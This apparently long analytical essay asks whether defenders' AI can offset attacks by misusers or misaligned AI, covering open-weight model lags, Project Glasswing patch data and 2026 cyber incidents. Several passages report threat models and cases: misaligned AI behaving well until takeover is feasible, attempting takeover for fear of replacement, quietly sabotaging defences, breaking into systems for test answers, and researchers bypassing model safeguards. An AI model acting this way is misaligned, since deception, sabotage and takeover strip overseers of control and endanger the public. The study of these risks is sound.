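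As critics of the contrast would predict, some systems misbehaved and a defender used another developer's AI against them. But the systems broke in to get test answers, not power, and the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observed that their techniques were mundane. Hugging Face also didn't know whose AI it was fighting until OpenAI came forward ten days after the break-in. Identifying the attacker also emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played American security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI. Until defenders know which model is attacking, they might be asking that same model for advice.

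### Good behaviour before an attack

A long record of good behavior would not show that the defending AIs are aligned. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano imagines a world where AI runs factories, writes most code and does most of the monitoring of other AI. While a takeover is impossible, a misaligned system gains nothing by attempting one, because people would correct it, so it behaves well, as an aligned system would. If both kinds of system are certain to behave well for ten years, those ten years provide no evidence of which kind a system is.

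Training could make this worse. If developers penalise an AI for disabling a server, it might learn not to do such things, or it might learn to do them only when nobody can detect or reverse them. Christiano thinks it is unclear which it would learn.

However, a misaligned AI may not be able to wait, because developers replace their models every few months. An AI that expects to be replaced might attempt a takeover even if its odds are poor. The multipolar post describes such early attempts as plausible, and a failed one would warn the defenders.

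Davidson suggested a test for whether an AI is deliberately doing poor work on defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI missed an excellent idea, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo was doubtful, because an AI could run many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and employees would disagree about whether this was sabotage or an honest difference in priorities. He conceded that the outcome could be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and was determined to build defences, but in his scenario the leaders trust it.

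### Why systems may fail together

Christiano thinks that in such a world, many other AIs would generally keep one badly behaved AI from being a problem by opposing it or alerting people. But he worries that the most capable systems might all have the same flaw. A takeover would then become possible for all of them at once, and each would have less to fear from the others if it expected them to join in. He calls his conclusions speculative and puts the probability of outcomes like this at "tens of percent".

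Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, raised the same concern about Buterin's essay. He wrote that even if there were hundreds of leading AI companies instead of three to five, they would all be using similar methods and data. He added that contaminated training data has already made one AI act like another. If the best systems were all misaligned and allied, the defensive technologies Buterin hopes for would have to come from those systems, which could build them badly or not at all.

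Competition could have a similar effect even if the developers used different methods. Kokotajlo expects that aligning a very capable AI would delay a company by more than three months. The leading companies would then be those that had not taken the time to align their AI, and the aligned systems would be too far behind to help.

These arguments about how training and competition work do not establish how strongly failures in different AIs would be linked. A flaw that depends on one company's choice of training tasks might not appear in other companies' AIs, but a flaw that arises whenever developers reward an AI for results they can't properly check probably would.

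### Why human misuse does not spread to the defenders' AI

A terrorist who uses a model to plan an attack does not change the goals of the copy that the police are using. Each copy can be aligned to its own operator. Even if the terrorist hides his plans for years, that is not evidence about whether the police's AI is loyal. His ideology could also spread to a thousand people without any of the police's AI systems adopting it.

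A human misuser's success in making his AI obey would be mildly reassuring, because the defenders can probably use the same method. A misaligned AI is evidence against the defenders' AIs being aligned, because whatever went wrong in its training may also have gone wrong in theirs.

A human misuser can still attack the defenders' AI by hacking it or planting a hidden loyalty in it. This is an additional task, and a difficult one for outsiders, though less so for company leaders and heads of government. A training flaw shared by every developer, by contrast, would compromise the defenders' AI without any effort by the attacker.

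### One misaligned developer or all of them

Suppose five leading developers each account for 18 per cent of the world's AI capability, and older, obedient systems make up the remaining 10 per cent. The table applies the earlier arithmetic, in which *r* is the number of units of defence needed to stop one unit of attack.

| Attacker | Attacker's share | Share used in defence | Attack succeeds if *r* exceeds |
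|---|---|---|---|
| Small terrorist group | 1% | 99% | 99 |
| Human in control of one leading developer's AI | 18% | 82% | 4.6 |
| One leading developer's misaligned AI | 18% | 82% | 4.6 |
| The same AI, when defenders dare use only a quarter of theirs | 18% | 20.5% | 1.1 |
| All five developers' misaligned AI, acting together | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |

If only one developer's AI is misaligned and the defenders know which, it faces the same opposition as a human who controls the same systems. It is still far more dangerous than the terrorist group, but only because it starts with 18 times as much AI. If the defenders don't know which systems are misaligned, some of the difference between misaligned AI and human misuse returns, because they may leave most of their own systems unused. The attacker can then succeed even if attacking takes only slightly fewer resources than defending.

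The contrast holds fully when all five systems are misaligned, because the defenders have then lost nearly all their useful AI to the other side, and a human outsider could not easily cause that. This assumes that the five systems cooperate, which is a separate question.

How much the contrast should affect estimates of risk therefore depends on how likely it is that every developer fails. Suppose each of the five developers has a 30 per cent chance of producing misaligned AI. If the failures are independent, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one developer fails but only about a 0.2 per cent chance that all do. Misaligned AI would be common and would almost always face aligned rivals. If a single shared cause decides all five results, the chance that all fail is 30 per cent. Independence gives much less protection when alignment is very hard. If each developer has an independent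 90 per cent chance of failure, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five fail.

Davidson concluded from Buterin's essay that a world where only one company solves alignment is safer than many people assume, and that this is a reason not to merge all developers into one project. In the example, a merged project with the same 30 per cent chance of failure would leave the world without an aligned leading AI 30 per cent of the time. To do better than five independent developers by this measure, it would have to cut that chance to below 0.2 per cent. If the five would always fail together, any reduction in the merged project's chance of failure would be enough.

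## Whether misusers' AI lags behind defenders' AI

Human outsiders cannot easily corrupt the defenders' AI, but their own AI might be just as good. The defender argument assumes capability parity, meaning that attackers' AI is no better than the AI defenders can use. Testing this assumption requires comparing the two sides separately on the quality of the best model they can use, the computing power they have to run it, and their freedom to use it without safeguards.

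People inside a leading laboratory may already have its best model, without safeguards and with plenty of chips. Outsiders can use a closed model, which runs on its developer's computers where the developer can monitor them, or download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how far an outsider's unsupervised AI lags behind the AI of well-connected defenders.

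### How many months open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

For each day in the period, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the lag. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted a closed model as significantly better only if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5 per cent of the resamples. This test favours open models. If Epoch instead required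 the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag would be six months.

Even six months may be too low an estimate of the lag. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, though these help defenders only if somebody uses them for defence.

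A newer measurement gives a shorter lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, but it grew by a day every day after that because nobody published a better open model. A single measurement like this depends heavily on how recently an open model came out, which is a reason to prefer Epoch's daily average.

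General scores may also hide differences between fields. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, using a version of Epoch's index restricted to that field. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the lag at four to seven months that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at six to ten months through most of 2025.

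AISI gave models 70 short tasks, some of which normally require an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated computer networks, including a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on these networks as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks and none had active defenders. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of a closed model released in February.

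AISI compared release dates, while Barry counted back from October, several weeks after the best open model came out. Barry's higher figure therefore does not mean that the gap widened after the summer.

### What a lag is worth when AI improves quickly

As Buterin's point about growth rates implies, the value of a lead measured in months depends on how fast AI is improving. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, uses METR's data to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the ratio between the two sides is

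2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open model can manage tasks of about seven hours. Faster progress would widen this gap in the defenders' favour, as long as the lag in months did not shrink.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking, though there is better evidence that it is several months long. Mozilla finds that open models' task lengths double every 3.9 months. If open and closed models both kept improving at their current rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose slightly between its two studies, while AISI's estimate fell.

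### A worked example of a danger threshold

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it scores 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The threshold is invented, but the scores come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Type | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 165 |
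| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Best open model in October 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Best closed models in October 2026 | 171 |

Closed models reached the threshold in April. If open models follow the same path seven months later, they will reach it in November. By then defenders will have models that score at least 171, so they will still be ahead and capability parity will hold. But anyone with enough hardware will be able to do whatever a model that scores 165 can do. The defenders' lead gives them seven months to prepare, after which the danger remains.

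If the lag stayed the same, a higher or lower threshold would change the dates but not the length of the head start. Defenders would also still have the better models afterwards. Whether that helps depends on whether a better model can stop what a worse one can do, which is again the question of offence-dominance.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored five points less than Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, so an attacker's model may become dangerous before it matches the one that first caused alarm.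 Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

A head start helps defenders more if they can prepare quickly. If preparation takes nine months, a ten-month lag gives them enough time, but a four-month lag leaves attackers five months to strike an unprepared target. A head start also helps more if the preparations last. A few months spent fixing software flaws can make a program permanently safer. Against something like Bostrom's easy atomic bomb, a head start only postpones the disaster unless governments use it to set up effective policing.

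The threshold matters less to someone trying to take control, because they have to keep winning against defenders whose models are months newer. The lag in quality is therefore better evidence that outsiders would fail to take control than that they would fail to cause a catastrophe.

### Computing power

Defenders' greatest advantage over small groups is computing power, although less of that advantage comes from training than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. For Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released in July 2025, it gives an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶, which it labels speculative. If these figures are right, Moonshot used about one eighty-sixth as much computing power to reach practically the same score (148.2 against 147.4) six months later. Misusers can also download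 Kimi K2.5 without paying for its training.

A misuser who obtains a capable model still needs chips to run it. A terrorist cell might rent or steal enough for some copies, while large technology companies can run vast numbers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that the biggest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. But demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply, so much of this hardware is presumably busy serving customers. In the earlier arithmetic, those chips count towards the defenders' share of the world's AI but not towards *w*, the fraction they use against an attack. To use those chips in an emergency, defenders would need a way to take them from paying customers.

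Small attackers may also get more for their money with cheaper models. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated attacks cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. With 10,000 dollars, an attacker could make about 120 attempts with Opus or 8,400 with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts would be a large advantage for someone who needs one lucky success, but they would not help if the cheaper model could not complete an essential step. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the others.

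Some attackers may not need a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips lag the best models by at most a year. People who run these models at home avoid the cloud companies that might notice what they are doing, but they have to accept a longer lag and very little computing capacity.

The assumption that attackers have far less AI than defenders is reasonable for a small group but may be wrong for a large state. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, cited an Epoch estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Terrorists who download a country's open models have AI of roughly the same quality as that country's government, unless the country's developers keep better models private, but the terrorists lack the government's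 data centres.

### Freedom from safeguards

Defenders' models are better, but attackers may be able to use theirs more freely. The developer of a closed model can look for signs of misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer loses these options permanently when it publishes the weights, since people can strip out the safeguards and keep private copies. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards on GLM-5.3, a public model, in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

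An outsider may therefore prefer a weaker model that nobody monitors. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that such models could transform cybercrime even though stronger ones exist. Cybercrime involves many different tasks, and no single one holds most criminals back. An AI agent that criminals run privately could help with several of them.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July, Hugging Face's security team had to fall back on GLM 5.2 because a leading American model's safeguards blocked the team's work. A defender in that situation has no lead over a criminal who has downloaded the same model. The lag in months between the best closed and best open models can therefore overstate the advantage of ordinary defenders, who may not be allowed to use the best closed models for security work.

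Z.ai used a similar argument to justify releasing GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted advanced cyberdefence tools to be available to small security teams and open-source developers, rather than controlled by a few closed-model companies. Critics answered that safeguards become harder to enforce once others can alter a model. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Another interviewee, Papadatos, thought this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

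Publishing a model gives small defenders and small attackers the same tool. But a defender such as a hospital may still lose if it takes longer to start using the tool than the gang attacking it.

### How the gap closes

Most outsiders catch up when a developer publishes a model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find and exploit security flaws. In August it judged the results serious enough to delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay adds little to a lag of several months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had argued in June that advances in open models made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. The later measurements suggest that this was premature for the strongest models, which kept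 a lead of some months, but that no single company could make that lead last.

Someone who stole a model's weights would immediately have an AI as good as the developer's and could run it without the developer's monitoring. The thief would start to fall behind again as the developer trained newer models. A thief who took research secrets instead would still have to train a model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

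A developer can also catch up through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. Just Security describes distillation as an established and often legitimate technique, but says it lets a rival gain abilities without paying for the computing power, engineering and safety work behind them. The rival doesn't get the stronger model's weights, so it copies only what its own model can learn from the answers.

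On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Their advisory also detailed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The next day, Associated Press (2026) reported that China had rejected the accusations.

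Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling it the core of the companies' development strategy. In November 2026, Reuters reported that an unnamed American official considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in July talks.

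The answer affects how long defenders can expect to stay ahead. A company that mainly copies a stronger model will struggle to overtake it, and American developers could slow that company down by detecting and blocking its requests. If the Chinese companies' own research matters more, blocking distillation would widen the gap less, and one of them might eventually take the lead. Because Chinese developers publish many of the best open models, outsiders everywhere would then have AI as good as any American defender's, or better.

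### Trying to keep the gap open

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes Google DeepMind's strategy against misuse, which is to stop bad actors from getting enough access to dangerous capabilities to cause severe harm. This amounts to creating and maintaining a gap between the AI capabilities available to attackers and defenders, rather than relying on defenders to match attackers.

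The company first works out how someone could cause severe harm with AI, then tests whether a model has the abilities needed. If it does, the company adds protections. It limits how many people can access the model's weights without someone else's approval, and has staff work with the model through secure interfaces. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors how customers use it, and may restrict risky abilities to vetted users. Removing a dangerous ability altogether would be ideal, but researchers have not found a reliable way to do this, and removal might make the model worse at useful work.

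Specialists then try to defeat these protections. The company gives the specialists advantages, such as full knowledge of how the protections work, because a real attacker might put in far more effort. The company can argue that a model is safe either because the model lacks the dangerous ability or because the specialists could not get access to that ability.

Another part of the strategy, called "societal readiness", is closer to the defender argument. The company proposes using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly fixing flaws in critical infrastructure, so that bad actors could not do severe harm even if they had the dangerous AI.

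Barak defended a related view in 2023, in the comments on Karnofsky's essay about reducing AI risk. Another commenter worried that malicious people might steal a model or use an open one, and said it did not seem safe to assume that AI-enabled defence would offset every AI-enabled attack. Barak replied that it was an open question whether AI helped attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity, but that it definitely helped whichever side had the stronger AI. He therefore favoured security rules for AI developers. The other commenter agreed but expected the security to have many gaps.

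Their positions are compatible, and together they make a better case for keeping defenders' AI ahead of misusers' than for relying on parity. If stronger AI helps whoever has it, defenders should try to stay ahead, and they have even more reason to if equal AI might not be enough to defend against misuse.

Barak also pointed out that very capable AI needs a lot of hardware, which governments might be able to track. He was discussing AI that escapes its developers, but a terrorist group running thousands of copies of a model would also need a lot of hardware. The other participant thought tracking it could put defenders in a very good position, but saw no sign that anyone was trying to do so.

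DeepMind's measures protect only DeepMind's own models. A developer that guards its weights perfectly cannot stop a competitor from publishing a similar model a few months later. Unless every developer that reaches a dangerous capability withholds it, the strategy delays misusers by roughly the time it takes another developer to release a similar model, and society has to have strengthened its defences enough by then.

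## Whether defenders act in time, judged by cybersecurity in 2026

A head start of a few months helps only if defenders act on it in time, and the defender argument assumes that they will. Cybersecurity is the best available test of that assumption because both attackers and defenders now have capable AI. In April 2026, Anthropic gave some defenders its strongest hacking model before anyone else, so a lack of good models cannot explain everything that has gone wrong since.

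### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly, and instead gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The company promised up to 100 million dollars in usage credits for the model and 4 million dollars in donations to open-source security groups.

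*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, gave the first results. Within about a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

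Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent deserved the high or critical rating. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate.

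By then, the hard part came after a flaw was found. Somebody had to reproduce each flaw, check that no fix already existed and write a report for the project's maintainers, who then had to design a patch and persuade users to install it. Many maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more Glasswing partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need the most advanced tools, of which Glasswing had reached about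 200.

### What share of the flaws has a patch

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
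|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 23 weeks, or about 23 a week, while Anthropic reported almost 3,500 more. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

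Four years is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of them describe no real flaw. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers don't announce, and the most recent reports were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows for a fix. For serious flaws, the share patched in May was higher, at 75 out of 530, or 14 per cent. But a patch protects only those who install it, and by November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which no human had examined.

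Outsiders have doubted the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. After nearly five months, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the company's dashboard with its public ledger of individual flaws. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

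Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its model look formidable. Garrity's count makes repair look even slower than Anthropic's does. But if the maintainers' ratings are right, the backlog contains fewer dangerous flaws than the early announcements suggested.

Companies that own their code have done much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security product, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. The comparison with 23 a week is unfair because the customers chose which flaws to work on. But Anthropic plausibly attributes much of the difference to companies being able to fix their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers and a slow process of confidential reporting. Who was responsible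 for the code seems to have mattered more here than how good the AI was.

The gap between finding and fixing also changes the arithmetic of attack and defence. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a system with ten flaws, an attacker who spends nine units of effort against nine units of defence can expect 0.9 usable flaws. This assumes that the defender closes every flaw it finds. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it closes only 12 per cent of them. The attacker can then expect

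9 × (10 − 0.12 × 9)/10 ≈ 8.

If the defender closes half of what it finds, the answer is about 5. Better AI on both sides would eventually favour the defender in the original model, but here it can do so only if repair speeds up too. The attacker still has to find the flaws, so Anthropic keeps the details secret at first. That secrecy delays attackers less once they have similar models.

### The suspension of June 2026

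For a few weeks in June, some defenders could not use the newest model. Anthropic had released two versions on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

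The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that weaker models it tested could do the same, and called the work routine cyberdefence.

How much defenders lost depended on who and where they were:

- Users of Fable 5 got it back on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
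- Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, two weeks into the suspension. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, American and foreign.
- Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, as The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported. The order had not mentioned that model, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.
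- ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access that Anthropic had already offered it. It received Mythos 5 only in September, Techzine reported, and without the newer version 5.1.

The suspension was therefore only a mild interruption for most defenders. Mythos 5 was three days old when it was suspended, so nobody can have relied on it much, and Anthropic's other models kept working. ENISA's wait of about three months was more serious, because the best closed models are only a few months ahead of the open ones and the wait took up much of that lead.

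The episode is still a problem for the defender argument, which assumes that defenders can use the AI that exists. Here a government cut off their access within hours because it was worried about attackers. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware cannot lose access this way. The power to suspend a model would be even more worrying if the government holding it were attempting a takeover, because it could start by cutting off its opponents.

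### Chismon's argument about autonomous defence

A defender with uninterrupted access to AI may still have to restrict what the AI does. In September, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published a blog post called "One does not simply defend agentically". Agentic AI carries out long tasks with little supervision. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record, Chismon argued that defenders cannot yet use such AI as freely as attackers can.

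One reason is that attackers can tell whether a break-in worked, so an AI can try something, see the result and try again. Defenders seldom get such a clear signal. If a company changes a firewall rule and then has a quiet week, the rule may have worked, or nobody may have attacked.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again. Defenders change systems that people are using, and a faulty patch could cut off every employee who works from home. Chismon remarked that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's computers and a clumsy defence that does the same. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which limits defenders to human speed.

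Byrnes expected people to distrust even good AI, and Chismon gives a practical reason for distrust that would apply even if nobody questioned the AI's loyalty. Aligned AI can still break a computer network by accident, and somebody will have to explain why.

Chismon argued from experience and gave no measurements of how much slower defenders are. He was also describing the present. His agency, the NCSC, is building Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and deal with weaknesses without necessarily needing a human, according to Computer Weekly. The NCSC also worked with the AI Security Institute on the institute's post *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, about how AI could greatly improve defence. Chismon agrees that this is possible but says it needs more time and research. For now, he advises organisations to start with low-risk jobs such as summarising intelligence for human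 analysts. The NCSC's framework for judging riskier jobs considers, among other things, whether an action is reversible, so some kinds of defence could become automatic long before others.

Defenders also may not need to match attackers' AI with their own. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that automated attacks are much older than capable AI. The WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to between 3 million and 16 million computers. Emotet, another malicious program, searched its victims' inboxes for unanswered emails and replied on their behalf. Measures that work against such programs should also work against many AI-driven attacks.

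Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Multi-factor authentication, which requires no AI, would help against some of these intrusions. But unlike WannaCry, an AI agent can adapt to each network it enters, so old precautions may not be enough against the best attackers. They would still let defenders save their AI and staff for harder cases.

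### Record patching, and then a surge in attacks

Martin wrote on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, when the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI might transform hacking within months. Encouragingly, nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

In October, by contrast, most of the 16 cyberattack response, technology and insurance companies surveyed by Reuters reported dramatic increases in breaches. Many put the rise between 30 and 100 per cent. The figures below come from the Reuters report, published in Claims Journal as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

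| Company | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times as many as a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on a year earlier, but severe incidents level |
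| Sophos | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier |

The two accounts cover different months, so they conflict less than they seem to. Attacks could have stayed near their usual level until September and jumped in October. Rapid7's figures fit this explanation least well, since one of its vice presidents described October as part of a year-long climb.

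Both sources are too weak to settle the matter. Martin's observation is a single sentence in a news story, without data. The Reuters survey gives numbers from named companies, but the companies counted different things over different periods, and most of them sell services that customers buy when they are frightened. Calls for help may have risen partly because of a widely publicised alarm about website software on 21 October. The counts also don't show how many attackers used AI. Reuters attributes the surge to AI on the word of experts, who blame freely available agents.

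The companies that reported no surge deserve some extra weight, because a surge would have been good for their business. Together, the figures suggest that intrusions rose in October, though not for every company's customers. It is less clear whether severe attacks became more common, though there were some, including the theft of 6 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) also reports that the security company CrowdStrike found activity aimed at more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries.

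The survey provides better evidence about defenders' capacity. Sygnia and Palo Alto Networks have good AI, but they had run out of available staff. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said his company turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as it had between January and June. Palo Alto Networks described an acute shortage of capacity across the industry.

The attackers were short of people too. Segal described an American company that tried to pay a ransomware gang and was told that the criminals were too busy and would return when they had capacity. The delay hurts a company with locked computers much more than it hurts the gang.

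### Outages from rushed patching

The alarm on 21 October concerned PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. Researchers had used AI to find long-hidden flaws in it, and European governments quickly took websites offline. But for anyone trying to use those websites, the effect was much the same as a successful attack.

Four weeks later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost much of the use of the internal network where its staff exchange classified information. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP patches, saying some systems had not come back up as expected. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reported that the disruption lasted three days and that the agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening. Sources told him that intelligence work had continued.

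This is very close to the accident Chismon had warned of in September, and it happened to one of the most skilled defenders in the world. AI's role is less certain. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press wrote in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that AI had helped find the PHP flaws. Matishak (2026) wrote in an earlier article, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw that caused the NSA's interruptions. The NSA itself mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

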